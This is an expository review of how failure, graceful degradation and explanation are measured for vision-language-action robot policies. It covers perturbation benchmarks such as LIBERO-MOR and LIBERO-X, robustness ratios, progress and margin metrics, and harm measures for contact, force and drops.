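# Measuring how robot learning systems fail and how well they explain their decisions

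## What failing gracefully and explaining mean for a learned robot

A system degrades gracefully if it loses function in steps, rather than all at once, when something goes wrong. Engineers have designed for graceful degradation since at least the 1970s, first in computers and later in cars. Roboticists now look for it in robots that learn their behaviour from data, and they also want these robots to explain what they did and why. Both properties are harder to measure than task completion, which most evaluations of robot learning rely on.

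A robot arm clearing a kitchen counter might have one camera beside the counter that sees the whole scene and another on its wrist that sees its fingers and whatever is between them. If a cable works loose just after the arm lifts a glass jar, and the wrist camera's picture goes black, the arm may carry on with the other camera and the angle sensors in its joints, and put the jar on the right shelf. It may drop the jar or swing into the cupboard door. Or it may stop, keep its grip and sound a buzzer until somebody comes. An evaluator who counts only completed tasks would record both the smashed jar and the safe stop as failures, and would record a success even if the arm knocked over a cup on its way to the shelf. For this reason, *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) recorded contact, force and drops as well as task success in tests that cut or froze the camera pictures of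 two robot models.

### Policies, episodes and success rates

A policy is the program that selects the arm's next movement. Many times a second, it takes in the latest pictures, and often the joint positions, and outputs a command. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, builds its whole account around the loop between observation and action, because each action changes what the robot can observe next. A small mistake therefore affects everything that follows.

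A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, so that it can take instructions in ordinary words. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, counts a model as a VLA only if it takes in images and a natural-language instruction and generates the control commands itself. This excludes models that only choose from ready-made skills, such as "grasp" or "open drawer". The distinction matters for failure because an engineer can test every ready-made skill beforehand but cannot list all the movements a VLA might produce.

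An episode (many papers write "rollout") is one attempt at one task, from the start until success, failure or a time limit. The success rate is the number of episodes that meet the task's goal condition, divided by the number of episodes run. Goal conditions can be strict. *SPECOLA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking robots against written specifications, gives a condition for stacking three bowls that includes limits on the tilt of each bowl, a horizontal distance of at most 4 centimetres between the centres of neighbouring bowls, and the return of both arms to within 15 centimetres and 20 degrees of where they began. The success rate therefore treats a robot that stacks the bowls perfectly but leaves one arm 16 centimetres from where it began the same as a robot that sweeps the bowls onto the floor.

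For this reason, *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) supplements the completion rate with the type of failure (a grasp that never held, an object dropped after a good grasp, a target out of the arm's reach), the path length, and the time taken. In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the field's usual metrics are coarse and mostly binary, and do not show what caused a poor result.

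To find out how a policy behaves in abnormal conditions, a tester applies perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input, the instruction, the robot's body or its surroundings that imitate those conditions. The tester might replace the wrist camera's picture with a black one, word the instruction so that it fits two objects, or lock a joint. Many perturbations can vary in strength, and the strength the tester picks is called the severity level. A black picture has no obvious severity levels, but the risks depend on when the blackout starts, because the robot can drop an object only after grasping it.

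### Graceful degradation in engineering

A fault-tolerant system keeps working normally when a part breaks. A building is fault tolerant if its backup generator can run everything as before when the power fails. If the generator can run only some of the lights and a slow lift, the building degrades gracefully. A brittle system works normally up to some limit and then collapses. The North American power grid failed this way on 14 August 2003, when lines failed in northern Ohio, their load shifted to other lines, those failed in turn, and the outage spread to about 50 million people.

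Much of the theory of the middle case comes from work on aircraft computers. In the 1970s the Draper Laboratory and SRI International were developing flight-control computers for NASA that could shed work after a fault, starting with the least critical tasks. John Meyer, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to evaluate such machines and found that the standard measures could miss a partial loss of service. In *Performability*, a retrospective, Meyer (1992) gives the example of a telephone network. Performance meant the share of calls that the network handled while all its equipment was sound. Reliability meant the probability that this share stayed above an agreed minimum for the whole busy period. Suppose the minimum is 90 per cent, and a fault lowers the share from 99 to 92. Callers get worse service, but neither measure reflects it, because the performance figure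 assumes sound equipment and 92 is still above the minimum.

Meyer (1980), in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems*, proposed a unified measure to close the gap. The evaluator lists the levels of accomplishment that the system might reach over a period of use, and calls the level it actually reaches Y. For any set B of those levels,

Perf(B) = P(Y ∈ B),

which is the probability that the system ends up at one of the levels in B. Plain success or failure is the special case with two levels.

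The formula works well for the jar task. Suppose two arms each run 100 episodes with a black wrist-camera image, and each finishes the task 60 times. In its 40 failures, the first arm sets the jar down safely 35 times and drops it 5 times, while the second sets it down safely 5 times and drops it 35 times. If B contains only "finished", both arms score 0.60. If B also contains "set down safely", the first arm scores 0.95 and the second 0.65.

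What the formula leaves open is how much worse a dropped jar is than an unfinished task. Meyer had at first built a worth for every outcome into the measure. In late 1976 he took it out again for the sake of generality, since anyone can still attach worths to the probabilities afterwards. (The choice returns whenever somebody wants a composite score, a single number made from several measures.)

Charles Shelton and Philip Koopman's 2003 framework describes degradation in terms of utility, roughly the amount of useful service that a system still provides. A graceful system loses utility gradually as more of its components fail. The number of cases makes this difficult to measure, since ten components that can each work or fail already give 1,024 combinations. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, the forerunner of the framework, deals with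 this by grouping components into subsystems and reasoning about the utility of the whole system from those groups.

Degradation of this kind protects some functions by making others less reliable, and somebody has to choose which. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, study cars in which a safety-critical program restarts on another control unit when its own unit fails, while less important software shuts down to make room. The manufacturer saves money on spare hardware, but the less important software becomes less reliable. Switching everything off is no longer acceptable in such a car because there is no driver to take over.

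*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) treats degradation as a temporary weakening of what the system must achieve, and recovery as the return to the full requirement. In its example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must regain sight of it within 5 seconds of losing it. In very murky water the limit loosens to 15 seconds, so the vehicle can wait or descend more slowly. The limit returns to 5 seconds once the water clears.

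Most of this work assumes an engineer who knows the system's parts, has ranked its functions and has decided which to give up first. A VLA comes with no such ranking. When the wrist camera's image goes black, the network computes a command from it as it would from any other image. Engineers can add a monitor or a stopping rule around the policy, but they have to test the policy to learn how it degrades.

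### Three meanings for robots

For a robot, "failing gracefully" can refer to the success rate, the damage a failure causes, or the robot's response to it. A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the other two.

On the success-rate reading, a robot fails gracefully if its success rate declines slowly as conditions get worse, without collapsing suddenly at any severity level. On the damage reading, it fails gracefully if failed episodes do little harm to people, objects and the robot itself. On the response reading, it must notice the trouble in time and respond sensibly. To do that, it needs a failure detector, which watches the running policy and warns when the episode is likely to fail. It then needs either a fallback, which is a deliberate alternative to finishing the task, such as stopping safely, refusing or asking for help, or a way to recover, such as picking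 up a dropped jar and finishing the job.

An arm's performance can decline slowly without the arm failing gracefully in any other way. Its success rate might slip from 90 to 80 to 70 per cent as the picture darkens, while every failure flings the jar off the counter. A soft, slow arm with weak motors might never break anything, but stop succeeding at the first hint of darkness and grope beside the jar until the time limit without detecting that anything is wrong. A third arm might have an excellent detector that calls the operator within half a second of the blackout, but a policy that keeps running and opens the fingers before the operator has crossed the room.

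A robot can detect a fault, stop as its fallback, and still cause harm. For example, if an arm halts while holding a pan over a flame, the pan burns.

Gao and colleagues similarly list robustness, safety and autonomy as separate things to assess, and they point out that these can conflict. Autonomy is the extent to which a robot works without human help, so every call for help lowers it. Yet a robot that goes without help it needs may endanger safety or the task. An evaluator who rewards autonomy alone would therefore prefer a robot that never asks for help.

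Recovery also needs to be measured separately, because a policy that rarely makes mistakes but never recovers from them can have the same success rate as one that often makes mistakes but usually recovers. A buyer with small children at home might well prefer the first policy. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) measures how often a policy completes the original task after entering a failure state, and *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports a recovery rate alongside the success rate.

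### Kinds of explanation, and what to ask of them

Older robots were built from separate modules, so an engineer could often trace a failure to the module that caused it. Psiris and colleagues observe that when a policy uses a single network to turn images into commands, it is particularly hard to tell which factors led to a given action. Researchers hope that explanations will help, but they use "explanation" to mean several quite different things.

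To produce a failure report, a model reviews the recorded images and sensor readings after the event and writes, for example, that the arm dropped the jar because the wrist camera lost its image. This model may have had no part in controlling the arm. A reasoning trace is text that a model generates before or alongside an action, such as "the jar is in the gripper; move it above the shelf". A person can read the trace in time to intervene, but confirming that the movement depends on the text takes a separate check.

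Other explanations are pictures that mark the regions of the camera image that most affected the robot's action. One way to find these regions is to cover each patch of the image in turn and measure how much the robot's command changes. The picture does not show which feature of a region mattered, so a bright patch over the jar could reflect its shape, its colour or its label.

Some explanations answer questions like "why not the other way?". *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, reports that people usually ask about a robot's plan because they expected a different one. A robot with an explicit planner can answer by adding the person's alternative to the planning problem as a constraint, solving the problem again and comparing the two plans. A VLA that goes straight from pictures to commands has no planning problem to alter, so a tester has to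 change its inputs and see what it does. The review also separates local questions, about a single decision, from global questions about how the robot makes decisions in general. "Why did it put the jar down just then?" is a local question, and the answer may not help predict what the arm will do at other times.

Evaluating an explanation, whatever its form, means asking whether it is true, whether it gives the real cause of the action, and whether it helps anyone.

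An explanation is accurate, as the term is used here, if what it says about the scene, the events and the fault is correct. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, and they note that this records an outcome but leaves its cause open. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. A video is enough to confirm that the cup stayed on the table, but identifying the cause requires evidence from the components involved.

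An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the action, whether or not those reasons are accurate. Suppose the arm sets the jar down and its trace reads "the wrist camera is dark, so I am putting the jar down". The camera is dark, but if the same policy puts the jar down at the same point with a working camera, the darkness was not the reason. Now suppose the wrist camera's picture has frozen on an old image of the jar standing on the shelf. The fingers open, the jar falls toward the floor, and the trace reads "the jar is on the shelf, so I am letting go". That explanation may well be faithful, but it is inaccurate because the jar was not on the shelf.

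How useful an explanation is depends on who receives it. A list of joint torques can be accurate and faithful but useless to a bystander who wants to know whether to step back. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) comes close to ranking usefulness above the other qualities for one application, a service robot that has surprised somebody, say by going the long way round a building. It argues that an explanation the user is likely to understand or accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour plausibly enough wherever people are likely to see it. This is defensible for a robot in a corridor, because little depends on the answer. It is a bad rule for the broken jar, because a technician who is told that the glass was slippery will fit rubber fingertips and leave the cable loose.

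## How task success falls as conditions get worse

To find out whether a policy's success rate falls slowly or collapses, a tester makes the conditions worse in steps, repeats the same tasks at each step, and plots the success rate against severity. The success rate under normal conditions is only one point on this curve. Researchers drew such degradation curves for image classifiers before they drew them for VLAs, and the robot versions have kept some of the earlier formulas and problems.

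### Building the curve

The tester first has to choose where to interfere. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses five places: vision (blurring, darkening or covering the camera picture), language (misspelling the instruction or adding irrelevant clauses), proprioception (falsifying or deleting the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper), action (delaying or dropping commands to the motors) and environment (changing the weight of objects or adding clutter). Testing these one at a time helps to locate a policy's weakness, because a missed grasp looks much the same whichever of them caused it.

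Chen and colleagues set three severity levels for each perturbation. A patch covers 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the picture, typing errors corrupt 3, 10 or 24 per cent of the characters, and commands reach the motors 1, 3 or 5 control steps late. The tester also decides when the perturbation starts. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) starts the robot with a good picture and corrupts the picture partway through, which is closer to a cable working loose than to a camera that is bad from the start.

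Each perturbed episode needs an unperturbed counterpart with the same task, starting positions and random seed. Pairing makes it easier to attribute a difference in outcome to the perturbation. It also reveals changes that cancel out in the overall success rate. Suppose that in 200 pairs, 60 tasks succeed without the perturbation and fail with it, while 10 do the reverse. The success rate falls by 25 points, but the perturbation changed the outcome of 70 episodes. A perturbation can accidentally turn a failure into a success, for example by knocking the arm off a path that was about to fail.

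Write S₀ for the clean success rate and S(p, s) for the rate under perturbation p at severity level s. The two commonest measures are

drop = S₀ − S(p, s), in percentage points, and

RR(p, s) = S(p, s) / S₀.

Relative robustness (RR) is a policy's success rate under a perturbation divided by its clean success rate. The mean over severities averages RR across the levels of one perturbation. The worst case is the lowest success rate at any level of any perturbation in the test.

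### Drops and ratios

The image-classification benchmark ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, had to deal with the same choice of formula. It degrades a standard set of test photographs in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels each. Its corruption error for a classifier f and a corruption c is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s),

where E is the error rate at level s and AlexNet is an early neural network that serves as a yardstick. Dividing by AlexNet's errors compensates for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. However, a classifier that makes fewer errors on clean photographs tends to get a better corruption error even if corruption costs it just as much accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing.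 On that version they found almost no progress between AlexNet and the much more accurate networks that followed it.

RR divides by the policy's own clean success instead of a reference policy's result, so it corrects for how good the policy was to begin with but not for how hard the perturbation is.

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to VLAs and, in its real-robot tests, measures robustness by how many percentage points the success rate drops. In one task, a robot pours water while digital noise corrupts its camera images. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, drops 60 points, from 70 per cent in clean trials to 10 per cent under noise. VLA-Adapter, a much smaller model, drops 40 points, from 40 per cent to 0. Its drop is smaller only because its clean success rate was lower. RR ranks the two models more sensibly, with π0.5 at 14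 per cent and VLA-Adapter at 0.

RR can mislead in a similar way. In LIBERO-MOR's language tests, the UniVLA model completes 46 per cent of the perturbed tasks and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 completes 55 per cent, but UniVLA has a slightly higher RR, at 58.2 per cent against 57.9. This is because RR is measured relative to each model's clean rate, which is only 79 per cent for UniVLA and 95 per cent for GR00T. Even a policy that succeeds in just 2 per cent of attempts, with or without perturbations, has an RR of 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the clean and perturbed rates next to RR, which seems the minimum acceptable.

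### What LIBERO-MOR found

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting both moka pots on the stove. LIBERO-MOR applies 22 perturbations at three levels to 40 of these tasks, with five seeds per task. This gives 13,200 perturbed episodes for each model. With 200 clean episodes per model and seven models, the total is 93,800 episodes.

Success on clean tasks ranged from 79 to 97 per cent. Averaged over all the perturbations, success fell to between 39.7 and 62.7 per cent, and RR ranged from 50.2 to 64.6. Clean scores predicted perturbed scores poorly. GR00T and a model called AVA-VLA both completed 95 per cent of the clean tasks, but GR00T completed 57.4 per cent of the perturbed ones and AVA-VLA completed 49.7 per cent.

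Covering part of the picture reduced task success the most, with an average RR of 32.7 per cent, followed by errors in the reported position of the gripper, at 39.1 per cent. Extra objects on the table reduced it the least, at 78.0 per cent. At the levels tested, late commands hurt every model more than missing commands did. This may be because a robot that misses one command in ten still acts on fresh information the rest of the time, whereas a robot with a constant delay is always reacting to a scene that has already changed.

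The averages hide large differences between models. The success rates below are percentages, and each group of three is for the mild, medium and strong levels, in that order.

| Model | Clean | Motion blur | Missing joint and gripper readings | Distracting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 56 / 26.5 / 2 | 61 / 33.5 / 6.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 65 / 34.5 / 0.5 | 69.5 / 72.5 / 70.5 | 69 / 68.5 / 71 |
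| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 | 68 / 39.5 / 0.5 | 67 / 64 / 60.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95 | 63 / 63.5 / 53 | 59.5 / 61.5 / 64.5 | 63 / 64.5 / 61.5 |
| UniVLA | 79 | 4 / 0.5 / 1 | 51.5 / 54.5 / 55 | 55.5 / 52 / 47.5 |

Under motion blur, the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fall towards zero as the blur widens. TBD-VLA's success rate drops 30 points as soon as blur is added, then barely falls further. UniVLA already fails at the mildest level, a blur of 5 pixels.

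The models rank differently when the robot loses its readings of its own body. TBD-VLA's success rate, which was steady under blur, drops to 0.5 per cent at the strongest level, where zeros replace all of these readings. π0.5 does as well there as at the mildest level. Perhaps π0.5 relies mainly on its cameras, but Chen and colleagues did not test this by retraining the models without the readings.

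Distracting instructions keep the original request and add one, two or three irrelevant clauses. With a single added clause, OpenVLA-OFT almost never succeeds, and AVA-VLA does as badly, with a success rate of 1.5 per cent. The other five models keep most of their success. OpenVLA-OFT does much better with rewording (61 per cent at the mildest level) and spelling mistakes (66.5 per cent), so its weakness is specific to added text.

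The large drops at the mildest perturbation levels need explaining before anyone relies on the absolute numbers. JPEG compression at quality 90, which few people would notice, lowers π0.5's success rate from 97 to 74.5 per cent, and a 10 per cent change in lighting lowers it to 74. At the mildest level of all 22 perturbations, π0.5 loses at least 21 points, and OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, GR00T and TBD-VLA each lose at least 17. It would be odd for such slight and varied disturbances to cause such uniformly large drops, so the perturbed runs may differ from the clean ones in some other way.

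The time limit is one possible cause. Chen and colleagues end every episode after 220 steps, whereas the example code for *SPECOLA*, the specification-checking tool, allows 520 steps for a task from LIBERO's "long" suite. A quarter of LIBERO-MOR's tasks come from that suite, and if any disturbance slows the robot a little, it might run out of time on many of them. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why π0.5 improves as the table gets more cluttered, from 75.5 per cent with one extra object to 82 with three and 93 with five. Until someone finds the cause, comparing severity levels with each other is safer than comparing them with the clean rate, on which every RR figure depends.

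### Slopes and cliffs

In an invented example, policy A has RR values of 60, 35 and 10 per cent at three severity levels, and policy B has 100, 5 and 0. Both average 35, but only A declines gradually. If the owner knows that conditions will stay at the mildest level, B is better. If the owner does not know this, A has an advantage because, unlike B, it starts to do worse while it can still do some of the work, so somebody may notice in time.

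A measure of shape therefore has to add the size of the largest fall and the point at which it happens. One simple candidate, with RR(0) set at 100 for clean conditions, is

D = the largest value of RR(s − 1) − RR(s).

Policy A has a D of 40, and the fall comes at the first level. Policy B has a D of 95, and the fall comes between the first and second levels. Among the real results, OpenVLA-OFT has a D of 99.5 under distracting instructions. π0.5 has a D of about 29 under delayed commands, where its success falls from 72.5 to 63.5 to 35 per cent.

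D cannot replace the mean. A policy whose success falls evenly to zero over three levels has a D of 33. TBD-VLA has almost the same D under motion blur, although it keeps two thirds of its success throughout. Reporting D, the mean and the level at which the largest fall occurs would distinguish all these cases.

The bigger difficulty is that there are only three levels. LIBERO-MOR's motion blur smears the picture over 5, 9 and then 15 pixels, and π0.5's success rate falls from 34.5 per cent to 0.5 between the last two. It may lose just under six points per pixel, or it may hold up until 12 pixels and then collapse. Testing more levels between 9 and 15 pixels would show which, because a steady decline would appear as several small drops and a sudden collapse would still appear as one large drop. Each extra level requires 200 more episodes per perturbation and model on LIBERO-MOR's design.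 Chance variation also inflates D, since the largest of several noisy differences tends to be too large. Running more episodes per level would reduce this bias.

### What the levels and averages depend on

Level 2 of one perturbation may not be as hard as level 2 of another, because the levels share no common unit. Lee and colleagues tested two models on LIBERO's long tasks with five kinds of image corruption, all at severity 5 on the scale of an existing benchmark. SmolVLA, a compact model, completed 71.5 per cent of the tasks with clean images, 63 per cent under motion blur, its best result with corrupted images, and 25 per cent under Gaussian blur, its worst. GR00T N1.7 did worst under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, completing 40 per cent. SmolVLA completed 56.5 per cent under glass blur, its second-best result of the five. Because the corruptions rank differently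 for the two models, no adjustment of the levels could make them equally hard for both.

Testers also adjust the severity levels to suit the models. Fu and colleagues used noise at levels 2 to 4 and defocus blur at levels 3 to 5 on their real robot, because stronger noise had caused every baseline to fail badly in preliminary tests. This is reasonable, since a test that every model fails cannot separate good models from bad ones. But the average scores for noise and blur then depend on the tester's choice of levels as well as the robot's weaknesses.

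Sometimes the levels of a single perturbation differ in kind. LIBERO-MOR's missing-readings test replaces a tenth of the policy's readings with the previous value at the mildest level, and half of them with zeros at the medium level. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls from 61 to 33.5 per cent between these levels, which could be due to losing more readings or to receiving zeros, which an arm may never produce in normal use. Plotting success against a physical quantity, such as milliseconds of delay or the percentage of the lens that is covered, partly solves this problem. Robot owners can then look up the success rate for the conditions in their own building, provided that the tester changed only that quantity.

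The overall average gives every perturbation equal weight. Ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations concern vision and only two the environment, so vision makes up 45 per cent of the score. UniVLA is weak on vision, with an RR of 39.5, and comes last of the seven models overall, with 50.2. If the five places of interference count equally instead, UniVLA's RR rises to 56.0 and it overtakes OpenVLA-OFT (54.3) and AVA-VLA (53.1). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a site with frequent communication delays would need different priorities from one with poor light.

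The worst case avoids the weighting problem, though it depends heavily on how strong the tester made each perturbation. It can also reverse a ranking based on averages. π0.5 has the highest average RR in LIBERO-MOR, but it failed in all 200 episodes under the strongest defocus blur. GR00T has a lower average, and its worst result under any perturbation is 16.5 per cent, which came from the largest errors in the gripper's reported position. GR00T is therefore the better choice of the two for a robot whose camera may go badly out of focus.

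### Memorised tasks and stacked perturbations

High clean scores on LIBERO may depend heavily on memorisation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-X* that LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes by little more than small shifts in the starting positions of objects. A policy can therefore pass by repeating one learned sequence of movements for each scene, with small corrections. LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 benchmark by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, tests for this by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Wang and colleagues report that performance fell sharply under minor changes in both LIBERO-PRO and a similar benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, which suggests that the models had memorised their training data.

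Memorisation also makes a flat curve harder to interpret. One LIBERO-MOR test removes descriptive words and spatial relations from the instruction with a probability of 25, 60 or 92 per cent. At these three levels, π0.5 succeeds in 60.5, 64 and 64 per cent of episodes, and OpenVLA-OFT in 59.5, 59 and 61 per cent. Neither does worse when nearly all the description is removed than when a quarter of it is. The policies may be good at filling in the missing details, or they may pay little attention to the instruction, because LIBERO averages only 2.6 tasks per scene and a policy can often guess the task from the picture. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by asking for a different task in the same scene and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes.

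LIBERO-X is an attempt to remove the shortcut. Its authors recorded 2,520 new demonstrations covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes, so that the same scene calls for about six different tasks, and trained five models on them. Their test has five levels, and each adds a new difficulty to the ones before:

1. Objects shift slightly.
2. Objects shift further.
3. Objects change places and irrelevant ones appear.
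4. Colours, textures and sizes change, and some target objects are of kinds the model never saw in training.
5. The instruction is reworded with the same meaning.

π0.5, the best of the five, went from 65.2 per cent at Level 1 to 53.2, 36.0, 24.1 and finally 18.0. The average over the five models went from 39.4 to 8.2. Wang and colleagues give the overall decline as 31.2 per cent, but this is a difference in percentage points. As a proportion, the models lost 79 per cent of the success they had at Level 1.

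The same confusion affects their reading of the individual steps. They describe the effect of rewording the instruction as modest because it lowered average success by only 3.3 points. But the average was already down to 11.5 per cent, so rewording removed more than a quarter of the remaining success. The last difficulty added in a stacked test has the least success left to reduce. Rearranging the scene (Level 3) caused the largest loss by either measure, 12.7 points or 43 per cent of the remaining success, so that result is more secure.

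Wang and colleagues also argue that the variety of training data matters more than the quantity. OpenVLA-OFT reached 29.0 per cent success at Level 1 after training on LIBERO-X's 2,520 demonstrations, and 0.9 per cent after training on more than 20,000 from LIBERO-Plus. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of variety, because the Level 1 scenes closely resemble LIBERO-X's training scenes, which puts a model trained on other data at a disadvantage.

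Success on this benchmark also depends on the time limit, which for each task is 1.1 times the average time a human operator took. Success improves considerably when the limit rises from 1.0 to 1.1 times that average, and levels off beyond 1.3. A tight limit therefore turns some slow but competent episodes into failures, and a curve measured under one limit may not hold under another.

LIBERO-X stacks perturbations as its levels rise, so its results don't show whether rewording an instruction is harmful in itself or only in a rearranged room full of strange objects. LIBERO-MOR applies one perturbation at a time and therefore misses cases where two together do more harm than their separate effects would predict. Testing all 231 pairs of its 22 perturbations, with nine combinations of levels per pair and 200 episodes per combination, would take 415,800 episodes per model.

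A tester could instead pick pairs that tend to occur together, such as dim light and motion blur, and compare the measured RR with the RR expected if the two perturbations acted independently. For example, π0.5 has an RR of 46 per cent when a patch hides a fifth of the picture and 65 per cent when commands arrive three steps late, so the expected RR under both is about 0.46 × 0.65, or 30 per cent. A measured RR well below that would mean that the perturbations make each other worse.

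### Progress and margins

All these curves have success on the vertical axis, and near 0 or 100 per cent it can hardly separate one policy from another.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, replace success with progress. A process reward model is a network that learns from recordings of robots to estimate how far a task has advanced, and its usual purpose is to reward a robot during training. Ji and colleagues use one as a judge. It gives each moment t of a video a progress value Φ(t) between 0 and 1, from which they calculate, among other things, the furthest point the robot reached,

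MP = the maximum of Φ(t) over the episode,

and the average distance by which it has slipped back from its best point so far,

CRA = the average over t of [max of Φ up to t − Φ(t)].

One study tested five policies on simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 episodes per policy and task. When the task was to arrange coloured blocks in order, two of the policies, Diffusion Policy and RDT, never finished. Diffusion Policy got three quarters of the way in 18 per cent of its episodes and RDT in 30 per cent. A success curve for either policy would therefore stay at zero as conditions got worse, but a progress curve could still fall.

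A policy can rank first on one measure and last on another, however. When the task was to put bread in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT had the highest average peak progress of the five policies (92.6 per cent) but the lowest completion rate (2 per cent). It also had the highest CRA, which is consistent with a robot that comes close to finishing and then undoes its own work.

The judge also makes mistakes. Ji and colleagues tested it on 1,800 pairs of moments from the same recording, asking whether the later view was an advance or a setback. It was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For small changes on real robots, it was right 66 per cent of the time. Everyday accuracy is likely to be lower because they had removed ambiguous stretches of video beforehand. They also did not test the judge on pictures as blurred or dark as those in perturbation tests, so it is sensible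 to film the robot with a separate camera that the perturbation does not affect.

Progress is especially useful as a measure on real robots, where each attempt takes a person's time. Lee and colleagues use it to score their real-robot trials, in which disruptions included switching off the lights and covering a camera. SmolVLA's average progress was 0.49 under these disruptions, and it rose to 0.61 with their method of adjusting the policy while it runs. In simulation, they also measured how far the policy's commands were from those it computed from a clean image. At the moment the image was corrupted, commands computed from the corrupted image were about twice as far away as the unused commands from the previous plan. This measure can show the effect of a disruption before the task goes wrong, although a large change in the commands may not affect the task.

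*SPECOLA* measures the margin by which each goal condition holds or fails. If two bowls must be within 4 centimetres of each other, the margin is +1 centimetre when they are 3 centimetres apart and −2 centimetres when they are 6 centimetres apart. When a goal has several conditions, its margin is the smallest of the individual margins, so one missed condition makes it negative.

The bowl-stacking task from the previous section shows why it is useful to keep the individual margins. Its benchmark awards 100 points for completing the task, 15 for stacking two bowls and opening the gripper, and 0 otherwise. π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 25 attempts, and all six failures scored 15. In one, the bowls were properly stacked but the arms did not return to where they began. In another, the arms returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four met neither the stacking condition nor the return condition.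 An engineer would need to fix different things in these cases but could not tell them apart from the scores.

Margins also show how much a success rate depends on where the benchmark sets the threshold for success. In one LIBERO task, the robot must put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One attempt passed by 0.056 millimetres and another failed by 14.9, though both left the pudding just inside the edge. A third failed by 448.5 millimetres because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead. In a task with two mugs and two plates, π0.5 failed 5 times out of 50, each time by less than 4 millimetres and with both mugs resting on their plates. Counting those attempts as successes raises its success rate from 90 to 100 per cent.

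Some successes are equally doubtful. OpenVLA-OFT passed the mug task 47 times, but when *SPECOLA* ran the policy for one more second, the mugs stayed in place for that whole second in only 16 of the 47. In one case, the gripper was still holding the mug when the benchmark recorded a success, and then lifted it off again.

*SPECOLA*'s case studies do not vary the severity of any perturbation. Doing so would be an obvious next step, because a policy's margins can shrink from 50 millimetres to 5 while its success rate stays at 100 per cent, so a success curve would not show the decline until the policy began to fail. The smallest margin is hard to interpret when the conditions have different units, since whether a tilt of 2 degrees counts as more or less than a gap of 2 millimetres depends on an arbitrary scale. Plotting each condition separately avoids that problem. However, the exact positions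 come from the simulator, and a tester with a real robot would have to estimate them using sensors with errors and delays.

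## How much harm a failing robot does

To measure the harm a robot does, a tester has to record what it touched, pushed and dropped in each episode, then decide how much of this counts as harm. That decision depends largely on thresholds, and changing one by a centimetre or two can multiply the number of episodes counted as harmful.

### Recording contact, force and drops

In their tests, Suh and colleagues cut or froze a robot's camera images. They sampled the state of a simulated arm 20 times a second and calculated six measures from the samples.

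| Measure | What counts | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended contact | The share of time steps in which the robot touches anything except the target object and the table | How hard the contact is, and whether the task required it |
| Displaced object | Another object stays more than 2 cm from its starting position for six samples in a row | Damage to an object that stays put |
| Sustained force | The largest contact force exceeds 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kg, for at least five steps (a quarter of a second) | Short blows, and what the robot was pressing on |
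| Drop | After a firm grasp, both fingers lose contact and the object soon falls more than 5 cm within a tenth of a second | Very short falls, and falls just before the task succeeds |
| Excess joint speed | Any joint exceeds the manufacturer's speed limit | Whether anything is in the arm's way |
| Closeness to joint limits | Either of two particular joints comes near the end of its range | The arm's other five joints |

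Franka, which makes the arm, specifies the limits on joint speed and position. No data sheet lists how far a robot may push a cup, so a tester has to find that threshold elsewhere.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) take each threshold from a safety standard, a hardware limit, a physical reference or an earlier benchmark, never from the behaviour of the policies under test. Their limit on contact force is 200 newtons, based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits how hard a robot may press on different parts of a person's body. A neighbouring object counts as disturbed once it has moved 5 millimetres, a distance they chose to separate a touch from a push. They treat a tilt of more than 15 degrees in a carried object as a sign that it might spill, and they limit its slip in the gripper to 2 centimetres and the torque in the arm's joints to 87 newton-metres.

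The borrowed limits fit the simulations imperfectly. The simulated scenes contain no people, so a force limit meant for human bodies is applied to cupboards and crockery, and 200 newtons could smash a wine glass but leave a worktop unmarked. The torque limit comes from the arm's four largest joints. The wrist joints have a limit of 12 newton-metres, so a wrist motor could reach seven times its own limit without being counted as a violation. No policy broke the torque limit in any test, and nothing slipped 2 centimetres in LIBERO's tabletop tasks, so a clean record on either measure doesn't show which policy is safer.

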